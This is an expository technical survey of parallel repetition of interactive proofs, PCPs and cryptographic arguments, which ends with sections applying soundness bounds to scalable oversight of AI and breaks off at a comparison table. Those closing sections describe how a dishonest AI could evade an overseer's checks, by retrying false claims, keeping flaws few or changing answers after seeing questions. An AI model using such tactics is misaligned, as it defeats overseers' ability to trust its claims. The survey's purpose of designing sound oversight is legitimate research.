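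He applies this to the CHSH game, which two ordinary provers can win at most 75% of the time, while provers who share entangled quantum particles can win about 85% of the time. The verifier can test for entanglement by playing many copies of the game and requiring the provers to win at least 80% of them. Ordinary provers almost always fail this test, and entangled provers who play each copy separately almost always pass.

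### The limit on the rate

Many researchers hoped for a strong parallel repetition theorem, with a bound of the form (1 − d)^(αk/L). The number of copies needed would then grow like 1/d for a fixed answer length, as it does for a single prover. Raz showed in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* that no such theorem holds.

His example is the odd cycle game. An odd number m of points lie on a circle, and the provers claim that they can colour the points black and white so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible because m is odd. The verifier sends Alice a random point and sends Bob either the same point or one of its neighbours, with probability 1/2 each. It accepts if the colours agree in the first case or differ in the second. The provers do best by agreeing on a colouring in which only one pair of neighbours match. The verifier picks this pair with probability 1/(2m),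 so the value is 1 − 1/(2m).

If the provers played k copies separately, they would lose at least one with probability about k/(2m), as long as this is small. Raz proved that they can keep the probability to at most a constant times √k/m. With 10,001 points and 10,000 copies, provers who play separately lose at least one copy 39% of the time, while √k/m is about 1%.

Like the provers in Feige's game, they achieve this by losing many copies together. They still lose each copy with probability at least 1/(2m), so they lose at least k/(2m) copies on average. If the probability that they lose at least one copy is only about √k/m, then when they do lose, they must lose roughly √k copies on average.

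The verifier therefore needs on the order of m² copies, not m, to bring the value down to 1/2. The odd cycle game is a projection game, so Rao's bound of order 1/d² copies is the best possible for such games, up to a constant factor. In *Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games*, Barak, Hardt and colleagues extended the counterexample to a wide class of unique games, in which each prover's answer determines the other's. They traced the slow rate to a gap between a game's value and a standard, efficiently computable upper bound on it, which does fall at the hoped-for rate.

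### Changing the game before repeating it

The verifier can avoid slow rates of error reduction by choosing suitable games. In an early version by Feige and Kilian, the verifier mixes two kinds of copies. In some it sends the provers related questions and compares their answers, and in others it sends them unrelated questions and checks nothing. The provers can't tell which copies are checked. Feige and Kilian proved only that the value falls polynomially with k, and Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Wigderson later proved that it falls exponentially with √k.

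Moshkovitz's method, fortification, gets close to the product rule. The verifier hides each real question in a set of related questions, and the prover has to answer them all. The verifier then uses only the answers to the real questions. For a fortified projection game with value s,

s^k ≤ value of k copies ≤ s^k + a small error

and the verifier can make the added error as small as it likes by using larger sets.

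In an ordinary game, winning some copies can restrict the remaining questions to a part of the game that is easier to win. In two copies of Feige's game, for example, a win in copy 1 means that Bob's second bit equals Alice's first, so Alice's guess in copy 2 must be right. Fortification spreads the questions so evenly that every sufficiently large part of the game has almost the same value as the whole, so such restrictions hardly help the provers. It also makes the game larger and the answers longer.

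### Entangled provers

If Alice and Bob share entangled particles, they can correlate their answers in ways that no prior agreement allows, although they still can't send each other messages. Schmidt and colleagues show that entanglement raises the value of a single copy of Feige's game from 1/2 to 9/16. It gives no advantage when the number of copies k is even, because their upper bound of 2^(−k/2) applies to every strategy that does not transmit information between the provers.

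For a long time, researchers could prove an exponential decrease only for special classes of entangled games. According to Jain's *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026), OpenAI then proved it for all two-prover games, with a rate that depends on d¹³, and Song improved this to d³. Jain gives a different proof of the improved rate. The bound has the form exp(−βd³k/L) for some constant β > 0, where 1 − d is now the value for entangled provers. Holenstein's bound for ordinary provers has the same form when d is small.

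### Three or more provers

With three or more provers, nobody has proved that the value always falls exponentially. According to *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025), the only known bound for all games is 1/A(k), where k is the number of copies and A is an inverse of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily slowly. The usual form of A stays below 5 for any number of copies a verifier could run, so the bound stays above 1/5 in practice. As of October 2026, *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (Braverman and Minzer, 2026) still describes convergence to 0 as the best result for general games.

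The GHZ game, which comes from quantum physics, shows the difficulty. The verifier chooses 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability and sends one bit of it to each of three provers. Each prover replies with a bit, and they win if the sum of the replies is even when the questions were 000 and odd otherwise. If one prover always replies 1 and the others always reply 0, they win in three of the four cases.

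No strategy wins in all four cases. Each prover receives a 0 twice and a 1 twice, so each of its replies appears twice, and the total of all replies over the four cases is even. Winning every case would require one even sum and three odd ones, which would make the total odd. The value of the game is therefore 3/4.

In the GHZ game, any two of the questions determine the third. Braverman and Minzer report that researchers thought such strong correlations were the main obstacle to extending two-prover methods to more provers. Researchers first proved that the value of k copies of the game falls at least as fast as 1/k^c for some constant c > 0, and later that it falls exponentially.

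Braverman and Minzer prove an exponential decrease for every XOR game, with any number of provers. In these games the replies are numbers modulo a prime, and the verifier looks only at their sum, as in the GHZ game. The proof replaces the game with one that has twice as many provers and adds random numbers to their questions. The new game's repeated value is at least as high as the original's, but it is easier to bound, by repeated use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The rate of decrease depends on the game, and the theorem gives no explicit formula for it. Braverman and Minzer disclose that they used several versions of ChatGPT to find relevant results from quantum theory and to help with parts of the argument.

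Earlier work had proved exponential decreases for some other classes of games, including projection games with any number of provers. The general question also matters outside the theory of proofs. According to *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics*, a strong enough theorem for one class of multi-prover games would imply new lower bounds on the time Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, need for some tasks.

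### Repetition that makes the error larger

With several provers, parallel repetition may reduce the soundness error slowly, but it never increases it. Repetition can increase the error for probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), which are long written proofs that a verifier checks by reading only a few randomly chosen places.

Suppose the claim is that one can colour the vertices of a graph with three colours so that adjacent vertices always have different colours. The written proof gives a colour for each vertex. The verifier picks a random edge, reads the colours of its two ends, and accepts if they differ.

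To repeat this in parallel, the verifier picks k lines and puts one end of each line in one list and the other end in a second list. The new proof has an entry for every possible list of k points, giving a colour for each point in the list. The verifier still reads only two entries, one for each of its lists, but each entry is now k times as long. It accepts if the two ends of each of the k lines have different colours.

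Take four points, numbered 1 to 4, with a line between every two of them. Three colours are not enough, but a colouring can satisfy five of the six lines, so the verifier accepts this false claim with probability 5/6. Suppose that in the repeated version it always puts the lower-numbered end of a line in the first list. A dishonest proof can then use this rule:

- If a list contains point 1, colour every point in it red.
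- Otherwise, colour every point in it blue.

Point 1 never appears in the second list, so all the colours there are blue. It appears in the first list unless all k lines miss it, which happens with probability 2^(−k). The verifier therefore accepts with probability 1 − 2^(−k). This is 7/8 with three copies, which is more than 5/6, and 1,023/1,024 with ten, where the product rule would give 16%.

The same trick works for any graph that is not 3-colourable. Chiesa and colleagues show that the soundness error of this proof system tends to 1 as the number of copies grows, and that for infinitely many such graphs the error rises with every additional copy. They also find that repetition fails to bring the error to 0 for a wide class of similar problems.

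The dishonest proof works because its entries contradict each other. Point 2 is red in some lists and blue in others, but it has a single colour in the original proof. Chiesa and colleagues derive an exact criterion from this observation, using a game in which the verifier sends each place it wants to read to a different prover. Parallel repetition brings the PCP's soundness error to 0 if and only if the provers cannot win this game with certainty. In the colouring example they can, because one prover always answers "red" and the other always answers "blue".

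The remedy, which Chiesa and colleagues call consistent parallel repetition, is for the verifier to also reject if the same point has different colours in different copies. This requires no extra coin tosses or reading. With four points and ten copies, the red and blue proof now passes only about 2% of the time. For every PCP with soundness error s < 1, the error with k copies is at most a constant times s^k, where the constant depends on the PCP and the claim but not on k.

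## Does parallel repetition work against a prover with limited computing power?

Parallel repetition does not always reduce the soundness error against a prover with limited computing power. Protocols that are sound only against such provers are called interactive arguments, and their soundness often rests on the difficulty of breaking an encryption scheme. *Does parallel repetition lower the error in computationally sound protocols?* (Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, 1997) constructs, for every number k, a four-message protocol that an efficient cheating prover passes half the time, whether the verifier runs one copy or k copies in parallel. Researchers had assumed for years that parallel repetition reduces the error of arguments just as it does for proofs.

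### Why the proof needs an efficient cheater

In the game-tree proof, the prover picks the best message at every node, which an efficient prover cannot do in general. A proof for arguments therefore has to use the other method, which turns an efficient prover B that passes k copies too often into an efficient prover that passes a single copy too often.

As before, the new prover plays the verifier itself in all copies but one. It can no longer search through all possible messages for these copies, so it has to estimate how likely B is to succeed after each choice, which it can do by playing the conversation to the end many times and counting how often all copies accept. But every trial needs future messages like those the real verifier would send.

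If the verifier's coins are private, its future messages may depend on coins it has already tossed. A prover with unlimited computing power can list all coin strings that fit the conversation so far and pick one at random. An efficient prover would have to work backwards from the verifier's messages to its coins. Haitner writes in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* that this seems infeasible in general. For example, if the verifier has sent an encrypted bit that it will reveal later, the prover must decrypt the bit to continue the conversation correctly.

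### The copying attack

The counterexample relies on such an encrypted bit. Haitner's (2009) lecture slides depict the encryption as a safe. For two copies, the protocol works as follows.

1. The verifier locks a random bit b in a safe and sends the safe to the prover.
2. The prover locks a bit of its own in a different safe and sends it to the verifier.
3. The verifier opens its safe.
4. The prover opens its safe, and the verifier accepts if the two bits are equal.

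An honest prover has the key to the verifier's safe, so it always succeeds. A cheating prover has no key and must choose its bit before it sees b, so it passes half the time. It can't send the verifier's safe back, because the verifier would reject it. The encryption must also be non-malleable, meaning that nobody without the key can turn one encrypted message into another with related content. Otherwise the prover could make a new safe that contains b without knowing b.

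The verifier sends safe 1, containing b1, in the first of two parallel copies and safe 2, containing b2, in the second. The cheating prover sends safe 2 back in copy 1 and safe 1 back in copy 2. When the verifier opens both safes in step 3, the prover learns how to open the ones it sent. The verifier accepts in each copy if b1 = b2, so it accepts in both with probability 1/2, whereas the product rule would give 1/4.

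For k copies, the prover has to send k − 1 safes in step 2. The verifier accepts if they contain an odd number of ones when b = 1 and an even number when b = 0. In each copy, the cheating prover sends the safes from the other k − 1 copies. If b1, ..., bk contain an even number of ones, the verifier accepts in every copy, and otherwise it rejects in every copy. The prover therefore passes all k copies with probability 1/2.

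This is consistent with the theorem for provers with unlimited computing power. Such a prover can break the encryption and pass a single copy every time, so the soundness error against all provers is 1, and the error for k parallel copies is 1^k = 1.

### A single protocol for any number of copies

In the protocol for ten copies, the prover must send nine safes in each copy. If the verifier runs twenty copies, a cheating prover can use the attack on two groups of ten, but succeeds with probability only 1/4. Bellare and colleagues' example therefore left open whether enough copies would reduce the error of any fixed protocol.

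In *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, Pietrzak and Wikström (2012) showed that they would not. In their eight-message protocol, the prover decides how many safes to use. It sends only a hash of the list of safes, a short fingerprint for which no efficient prover can find a second list. It then proves in a short separate argument that it knows a list with this fingerprint. The verifier's work therefore hardly depends on the length of the list.

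The protocol now uses numbers from 0 to 16 instead of bits, and the verifier accepts if its own number and the prover's numbers add up to a multiple of 17. A prover that duplicates safes from the other copies passes all of them with probability about 1/17, for any polynomial number of copies. Pietrzak and Wikström prove that the error of a single copy is below 3/4. If the errors multiplied, 100 copies would have an error below about one in three trillion, but the actual error is at least about 6%.

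The number 17 comes from their proof. Given a prover that passes one copy with probability δ, they construct a way to guess the verifier's encrypted number correctly with probability close to δ²/8. For δ = 3/4 this is 7%, which is better than the 1/17 (5.9%) chance of a blind guess and would therefore break the encryption. If the verifier encrypted a bit instead, a blind guess would be right half the time, so the same calculation would not show that the encryption is broken.

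So far, the protocol tests only whether the prover knows a key. To get an argument for actual claims, Pietrzak and Wikström adapt the test so that it needs no key, and let the prover choose between taking the test and proving the claim by an ordinary proof with a tiny soundness error. An honest prover chooses the proof, while a cheating prover chooses the test.

Parallel repetition can even increase the error if the verifier uses the same secret key in all copies. In another of Pietrzak and Wikström's examples, the verifier sends an encrypted random bit and the prover has to name the bit. Before answering, the prover may ask the verifier to decrypt one message, other than the one the verifier just sent in that copy. In a single run, the prover can only guess. In two parallel copies, it submits each copy's encrypted bit in the other copy, learns both bits, and passes almost every time.

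### Sequential runs avoid the problem

None of these attacks work in sequential repetition, because the verifier doesn't create the safe for run 2 until run 1 is over. The soundness proof is also easier. If an efficient prover passes all k runs with probability noticeably above s^k, then there is some run, say the fifth, that it passes with probability above s, given that it has passed the first four.

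We can turn the original prover into an efficient cheating prover for a single run. The new prover plays the first four runs alone, tossing the verifier's coins itself, and starts again if any run fails. Since the original prover passes these runs with noticeable probability, a polynomial number of attempts is enough. The real verifier joins only for run 5, after the other four are finished, so the new prover never has to simulate the rest of a conversation that the real verifier has begun.

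### Three messages

Bellare and colleagues also proved that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially for arguments with at most three messages, even with private coins. In such a protocol the verifier sends only one message, so the new prover has no later verifier messages to imitate. But the prover may not know whether the real verifier will accept, because the decision can depend on private coins. An obvious strategy is to look for messages that make the other k − 1 copies accept.

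*Parallel Repetition Theorems for Interactive Arguments* (Chung and Liu, 2010) describes how this can go wrong. Suppose B passes all ten copies with probability 0.1% and otherwise fails in exactly one copy, chosen at random. If the nine simulated copies accept, the real one usually fails, so the new prover passes only about 1% of the time. The product rule requires it to pass with probability 0.001^(1/10), or about 50%.

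However, B passes any given copy 90% of the time, so the new prover can simulate the other nine copies with ordinary random coins and ignore their verdicts. In general, when B's failures follow this pattern, the new prover can simulate one copy this way and treat B as a prover for k − 1 copies. Ran Canetti, Shai Halevi and Michael Steiner developed this method. According to Chung and Liu, the error of three-message arguments falls at the same rate as for independent trials, whether the verifier requires all copies to accept or only a threshold number.

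### Public coins

Parallel repetition works for public-coin protocols with any number of messages. Huang and Kalai (2025) explain in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* that the copying attack fails here because the verifier's messages are just random coins. A cheating prover gains nothing from the messages in other copies, since it could have tossed such coins itself.

For the same reason, the new prover can easily continue a conversation. An algorithm by Johan Håstad, Rafael Pass and colleagues works as follows.

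1. The new prover picks one of the k copies at random for the real verifier.
2. In each round, it receives the real verifier's message and makes up random messages for the other copies. It also makes up all later messages in all copies, including the real one.
3. It runs B on these messages. If any copy rejects, it tries again with new random messages.
4. Once all copies accept, it keeps the messages for the current round, discards the later ones, and sends B's answer in the real copy to the real verifier.

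An earlier method by Pass and Muthuramakrishnan Venkitasubramaniam sampled continuations within continuations, so the number of samples grew exponentially with the number of rounds. The new algorithm avoids this, but its original analysis did not give the full product rule. In Chung and Liu's *Tight Parallel Repetition Theorems for Public-coin Arguments* (2009), a better analysis of the same algorithm does. If B passes all k copies with probability e, the new prover passes one copy with probability at least

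e^(1/k) × (1 − ξ)

where ξ is a loss that can be as small as one likes. Apart from this loss, the bound is the same as for unlimited provers, and so is the main inequality in the proof.

The new prover's running time is polynomial in the length of the claim, k, 1/e and 1/ξ. If B succeeds once in a million attempts, the new prover may need millions of trial continuations per round. If e is negligible, meaning it falls faster than 1/n^a for every constant a as the key length n grows, the search takes too long and the proof does not apply. The soundness error of k copies is therefore at most s^k plus a negligible amount.

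### Letting the verifier stop early

Haitner showed that a slight change to the verifier makes parallel repetition work for any argument. Suppose the protocol has m rounds, each consisting of a message from the verifier and a reply. In each round, the new verifier stops and accepts with probability 1/(2m), and otherwise continues as before.

This change never makes an honest prover more likely to fail, but it can make a cheating prover more likely to succeed. If the original verifier rejects a false claim with probability at least d, the new verifier rejects it with probability at least d/2. For example, with ten rounds and d = 0.5, the new verifier has a 60% chance of not stopping early, so the soundness error rises from 0.5 to at most about 0.7.

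In return, the new prover can estimate B's chances. To do this, it assumes that the real verifier stops and accepts at the end of the current round. The real verifier then sends no further messages, so the new prover only has to simulate the other copies.

This assumption could distort the estimate if B did much worse whenever the real copy stopped early. Haitner shows that only a few copies can have such a large effect. If many did, at least one of them would stop early in almost every conversation, and B would hardly ever pass all copies. A copy chosen at random therefore probably does not have this effect.

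Berman and colleagues use a stopping probability of 1/m and show how early stopping defeats the copying attack. The counterexample has two rounds, so each copy stops in the first round with probability 1/2. The cheating prover can replace the safes of the copies that stop then with its own. But if any remaining copy stops in the second round, that copy's safe stays locked, and the prover cannot open it in the other copies. With forty copies, the probability that none stops in the second round is (3/4)^40, or about 1 in 100,000. A prover that plays each copy separately passes each with probability 7/8 and all forty about 0.5% of the time, so linking the copies now lowers its chance of success.

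Haitner's original bound falls slowly as copies are added. If a single copy of the original m-round argument has error 1 − d, the error of k modified copies is at most (1 − d)^(dk/m^4), ignoring constant factors in the exponent. Berman and colleagues improved this to (1 − d)^(k/m). With ten rounds and d = 0.1, the improvement reduces the number of copies needed to guarantee a given error by a factor of about 10,000.

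They also showed that the factor 1/m is unavoidable for this method. In their example, the verifier usually accepts at the start, so only a few copies remain for the copying attack, which makes it much more likely that none of them stops at the wrong moment. When they published their result in 2021, it was still open whether some other change to the verifier could do better for every argument without extra rounds or further assumptions.

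Chung and Liu's alternative uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The parties run the whole protocol under the verifier's encryption, so the prover cannot tell the verifier's messages from encryptions of meaningless data and can simulate them. The error then falls at least as fast as s^(k/2), whatever the number of rounds. This requires a stronger cryptographic assumption, and Berman and colleagues consider it highly impractical because the parties must carry out every step on encrypted data.

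### Provers with quantum computers

The proofs above run B many times from the same point in the conversation. If B is a quantum computer, measuring its answer can change its state, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state beforehand. Earlier work had shown how to repair the state so that B is almost as likely to succeed as before, but the repaired state may still contain information about previous attempts. B could use this information to recognise the real verifier's question, which stays the same in every attempt while the others change, and fail on purpose.

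Huang and Kalai solve this by asking B many dummy questions, more than its memory can hold. They prove that, for public-coin protocols with m messages, the error of k copies is at most

2^(−β(1 − s)²k/m²) + a negligible amount

for some constant β > 0. Doubling the number of messages can therefore require four times as many copies. For three-message protocols, they prove an exponential decrease even with private coins.

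They left longer private-coin protocols open. *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* (preprint, September 2026) gives a bound for modified versions of such protocols. Apart from a negligible term, the bound depends only on the number of copies, the threshold and the error of a single copy, not on the number of rounds.

### Which bound applies to a given protocol

Suppose a protocol relies on an encryption scheme and has soundness error 1/2 against efficient provers. Twenty sequential runs reduce the error to about one in a million, plus a negligible amount. Twenty parallel copies do the same if the protocol has at most three messages or uses public coins. If it has four or more messages and private coins, the single-run error of 1/2 guarantees no bound better than 1/2 for twenty parallel copies. The error may still fall, since the counterexamples are designed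 to let a prover link the copies, but showing this requires a separate proof for the specific protocol.

Repetition also can't make up for weak encryption. If all copies use the same key and a prover has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it, its chance of passing all the copies may be at least that high, however many there are.

A protocol that is sound against all provers doesn't have these problems. If s is its soundness error against all provers, then k parallel copies have error at most s^k, even with private coins and many messages, and this bound covers efficient provers too. But s may be larger than the error against efficient provers alone. If efficient provers can pass one copy at most half the time but an unlimited prover can pass 90% of the time, the theorem for proofs guarantees only 0.9^k. The verifier then needs 132 parallel copies to guarantee an error below one in a million,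 whereas 20 would be enough if the bound were 0.5^k.

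## What does an error bound tell an overseer who makes only a few checks?

Suppose an overseer, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, can make only three checks on each claim that a more capable AI makes. The overseer acts as the verifier and the AI as the prover. Each check has soundness error 1/2, an honest prover of a true claim always passes, and the overseer carries out every check correctly. By the product bound s^k, a given false claim passes all three checks with probability at most 1/8.

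The overseer probably wants to know how likely it is that a claim that has passed is false. The error bound alone doesn't determine this, because it also depends on what fraction of the AI's claims are false.

### How many accepted claims are false?

Suppose an overseer checks 1,000 claims, half of them false. All 500 true claims pass. If the AI does as well on the false claims as the bound of 1/8 allows, an average of 62.5 of them pass too. The overseer then accepts 562.5 claims on average, and about 11% of these are false. If 900 of the 1,000 claims are false, with the same checks and the same bound, an average of 112.5 false claims pass along with the 100 true ones, so about 53% of the accepted claims are false.

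In general, let f be the share of claims that are false and C the completeness error of all k checks together. Bayes' rule gives

Pr[claim is false, given that it passed] ≤ f s^k / (f s^k + (1 − f)(1 − C))

With C = 0, each passed check multiplies the odds that the claim is false by at most s. If nine in ten claims are false and s = 1/2, the odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to at most 9 to 8 after three passed checks and 9 to 1,024 after ten, which is a probability of about 0.9%. With the same s, ensuring that at most 1% of accepted claims are false takes seven checks per claim if half the claims are false, ten if 90% are, and seventeen if 99.9% are.

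A completeness error slightly raises the share of accepted claims that are false, because the overseer rejects some true claims. If an honest prover fails each check 5% of the time, the 11% rises to 13% and the 53% rises to 57%.

The overseer seldom knows f, and a dishonest AI can influence f by choosing which claims to make. In the extreme case, as with the dealer who brings only identical balls, every accepted claim is false. The overseer can still limit the number of false claims it accepts. If it checks each of 1,000 claims three times, it will accept at most 125 false ones on average, whatever f is.

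In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) distinguish the two quantities in a protocol for people reviewing a language model's claims. Each passed check multiplies a running evidence value by 1/s, and the reviewer accepts the claim once the value reaches a threshold. After three passes with s = 1/2, the value is 8. They point out that this value is not the probability that the claim is true. In the example above, 11% of the claims with a value of 8 are false in one case and 53% in the other.

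### Retries and large numbers of claims

The bound s^k applies to one attempt at one claim. With ten checks and s = 1/2, a false claim passes with probability at most 1/1,024. If the AI can submit it 1,000 times and faces new random questions each time, the probability that it passes at least once can be as high as

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 62%

After 710 attempts, the probability that a false answer has passed at least once can exceed one half. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if a program simply keeps generating false answers until one passes. Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee their error bound only for one review of an unchanged claim. If the model revises its answer after a rejection, a new review begins, and the bound does not cover the whole series of attempts.

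If honest provers never fail, the overseer can refuse to look at a claim again after its first failure, but it must then recognise the claim when the AI rewords it. Alternatively, the overseer can allow a smaller error on each new attempt. Suppose it wants the total error over all attempts to stay below 1/1,024. It can allow attempt number j an error of at most 1/1,024 × 1/(j(j + 1)), because the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. With s = 1/2, the first attempt then needs 11 checks, the tenth 17 and the thousandth 30.

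The same reasoning applies to many different claims. If N of them are false and the overseer runs k checks on each, then

Pr[at least one false claim passes] ≤ N s^k

The bound simply adds up the error probabilities of the individual claims, so it holds even if the AI coordinates its answers across them. To keep the total below a target e, the overseer needs

k ≥ ln(N/e) / ln(1/s)

checks per claim, which grows only with the logarithm of N. With s = 1/2 and e = 1%, one false claim requires 7 checks, a thousand require 17 each, a million 27 and a billion 37. Since the overseer doesn't know which claims are false, it has to run these checks on all of them and use the total number of claims for N. A million claims therefore take 27 million checks.

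### One flaw in a long answer

These numbers are small because each check exposes a false claim half the time. If the claim is that a long answer contains no mistakes, and each check covers only a small part of the answer, a check may expose a mistake far less often.

Zhang and colleagues use a conference schedule as their running example. A language model produces the schedule, along with a claim that it has no conflicts. This means that each session's speakers and room are available, and that no speaker or room is booked for two sessions at the same time.

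1. Before talking to the model, the organiser writes down every requirement that the schedule has to meet.
2. The organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries and records.
3. The organiser compares them with the original records. If they don't match, or the requirement fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. Otherwise the organiser picks another requirement at random, possibly the same one again.

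If the schedule lists Lee as a speaker from 10:00 to 10:30 and as a panellist from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser finds the conflict when checking that pair of sessions, regardless of the model's output. With J requirements, a schedule with one conflict passes a single random check with probability 1 − 1/J.

For a schedule with ten sessions, Zhang and colleagues' list has 100 requirements: one availability check for each session, plus a room check and a speaker check for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the schedule fails only one requirement, it passes twenty random checks with probability 0.99^20, or 82%. Detecting the flaw with 95% probability takes 299 random draws, while checking all 100 requirements once is certain to find it.

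The random draws are inefficient partly because they repeat requirements. The next table gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of detection when the list has 200 requirements, with and without replacement.

| Requirements that fail, out of 200 | Draws with replacement | Draws without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 598 | 190 |
| 2 | 299 | 155 |
| 10 | 59 | 51 |
| 20 | 29 | 27 |
| 50 | 11 | 11 |

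Avoiding repeats saves many draws when there is only one flaw, but the organiser still has to check 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding it. With fifty flaws, avoiding repeats makes no difference. If the share of requirements that fail is at least ε, about 3/ε draws are enough for a 95% chance of finding a flaw, however long the list is.

If a schedule has ten flaws, 59 random draws with replacement miss all of them less than 5% of the time, but if it has only one flaw, they miss it 74% of the time. If the organiser can accept a few conflicts, 59 draws may be enough. If a single conflict makes the claim false, an AI that wants to deceive the organiser only has to keep the number of conflicts low. Checking entries that look suspicious may also help in practice, but the guarantee covers only the random draws, because the organiser cannot say in advance how likely those extra checks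 are to find the flaw.

The schedule must also stay fixed. If the model could change it after receiving the question, it could move Lee's panel whenever the organiser asked about Lee, and every check would pass.

A few checks are enough only if a false claim must fail many of the possible checks. Some claims already have this property. For others, the overseer can require the prover to present its work in a form where any mistake makes many checks fail. In Shamir's protocol for unsatisfiable formulas, for example, a dishonest prover has to send a wrong polynomial, which differs from the right one at almost every point.

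### Protocols that need few human judgments

Shamir's protocol first translates the claim into polynomials, which requires a precise formula. Many tasks for AI systems have no such formula because they depend on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Whether the contract is correct depends on what an expert thinks of each passage, and having an expert read every draft during training would cost too much.

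They describe such a task as a computation that sometimes queries an oracle, a function whose workings nobody can see. The oracle may stand for a human expert or a large database. The AI runs the whole computation and claims a result, and the overseer wants to check that result with far fewer oracle queries than the computation needs.

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no protocol can do this efficiently for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the overseer has to check every answer, just as the organiser has to go through almost the whole list to find one conflict. Debate, in which a second AI argues against the first, is one way to avoid this limit, but it requires one of the two to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues instead use a single AI and restrict the computation.

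The analysis mainly covers robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To claim a wrong result, the AI must misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, so about 1/ε random checks will probably find a misreported one.

Their simplest protocol for robust computations works as follows.

1. The AI writes down every question that the computation asks the expert, with the answers, and sends the overseer a hash of this list. As in Pietrzak and Wikström's protocol, the hash is a short fingerprint that ties an efficient prover to one list.
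2. The AI proves, in a short interactive argument, that it knows a list with this fingerprint for which the computation gives the claimed result.
3. The overseer picks roughly 1/ε random entries, and the AI reveals them.
4. The overseer puts these questions to the expert and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

The second step covers the calculation and the last two cover the expert's answers. The protocol takes a constant number of rounds, but it relies on a hash, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

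Chen and colleagues also give a proof that is sound against all provers. It needs more judgments if the questions come in stages, with later questions depending on earlier answers. With d stages, it needs on the order of σd/ε judgments, up to logarithmic factors, where the overseer increases σ to lower the soundness error. One building block, an older protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum, has a constant error. Chen and colleagues reduce this error to 2^(−σ) by running σ copies in parallel, which works because the protocol is a single-prover proof.

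Another of their protocols doesn't need robustness and asks the oracle only one question. It assumes that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The AI commits to one polynomial for its questions and another for the answers, and the overseer compares them with the oracle at a random point. A single wrong answer changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so one comparison will probably reveal it. A database can be extended to such a polynomial by a standard method, but an expert judging a contract can assess only its passages, not the points in between.

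### When is human judgment robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment, since people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few of their answers would not mean much. They suggest that many tasks can be made robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

How much this helps depends on how the computation combines the answers. Suppose a contract has 200 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is. The overseer could have eleven people judge each passage and go by the majority, for a total of 2,200 judgments. If one passage is bad and all eleven people would say so, the AI needs to misreport only six judgments to make the contract look acceptable. Finding at least one of these six with 95% probability takes 1,097 random draws with replacement, whereas asking one person about every passage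 takes 200 judgments. The majority vote protects against individual mistakes, but a bad passage still affects only its own eleven judgments.

The assumption fits better if the result is a majority over all the answers. If 700 of 1,000 judgments are unfavourable, the AI has to misreport at least 201 of them to claim a favourable majority, and 14 random checks find at least one of these with 95% probability. But then the overseer could ask a random sample of people and estimate the majority without the AI's help. The protocols become useful when the computation is still robust but does more with the answers, such as using earlier ones to choose later questions.

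### Resetting the AI

In all these protocols the AI must settle on its list of answers before it knows which ones the overseer will check. A hash can force this if the AI's computing power is limited. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the overseer running the AI on its own machine, as it often does. The overseer can save the AI's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the AI will have no memory of the first.

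For example, suppose the AI claims that it can colour the three corners of a triangle black and white so that no two corners match, which is impossible. The overseer picks two corners at random and asks for their colours one at a time. An AI that remembers the first question can always pass by answering "black" and then "white". If the overseer resets the AI between the questions, the second answer can't depend on the first question. The AI's possible answers then amount to one fixed colouring, in which at least two corners match, so the overseer finds a matching pair with probability at least 1/3.

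The odd cycle game uses two provers for the same purpose. In effect, a reset lets one AI play both Alice and Bob. Guan and colleagues prove that a single resettable prover can replace the provers in any multi-prover proof with the same soundness error.

Their protocol for ε-robust computations has these steps.

1. The AI runs the computation and encodes the complete record, including the expert's answers, in an error-correcting code. This is a longer string in which any two different records differ in many places. The AI doesn't send the string, but the overseer saves the AI's state at this point.
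2. The overseer checks that the string is close to the encoding of a record that leads to the claimed result. It needs to read only a few places and resets the AI before each one. The AI also sends some further strings to help with this check, which the overseer reads in the same way.
3. The overseer picks (ln 6)/ε of the expert's answers at random, rounded up, or all of them if there are fewer. With the AI's help, it recovers these answers and the corresponding questions from the string.
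4. The overseer puts the questions to the expert and accepts only if every answer agrees and all the other checks pass.

A dishonest AI can succeed in three ways. It may pass the check in step 2 with a string that encodes no valid record, it may get the overseer to recover the wrong entries in step 3, or it may be lucky in the choice of questions for the expert. Each of the first two has probability at most 1/12. For the third, more than a share ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, so all t sampled answers are right with probability at most

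(1 − ε)^t ≤ e^(−εt) ≤ 1/6

for t ≥ (ln 6)/ε. The total is 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/3, and this bound holds even if the AI has unlimited computing power. Honest provers always pass.

With ε = 0.1, one run takes 18 human judgments. The overseer can repeat the protocol, resetting the AI to its initial state before each run, and accept only if every run succeeds. The runs are independent because the AI cannot remember earlier ones. Thirteen runs take 234 judgments and reduce the soundness error from 1/3 to below one in a million. If one wrong answer in 200 can change the result, ε must be below 1/200, and the formula gives more than 358 judgments per run, so the overseer asks about all 200 answers and saves no judgments.

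The following table compares the protocols.

| Protocol | Main assumptions | Questions to the expert or database | Soundness error |
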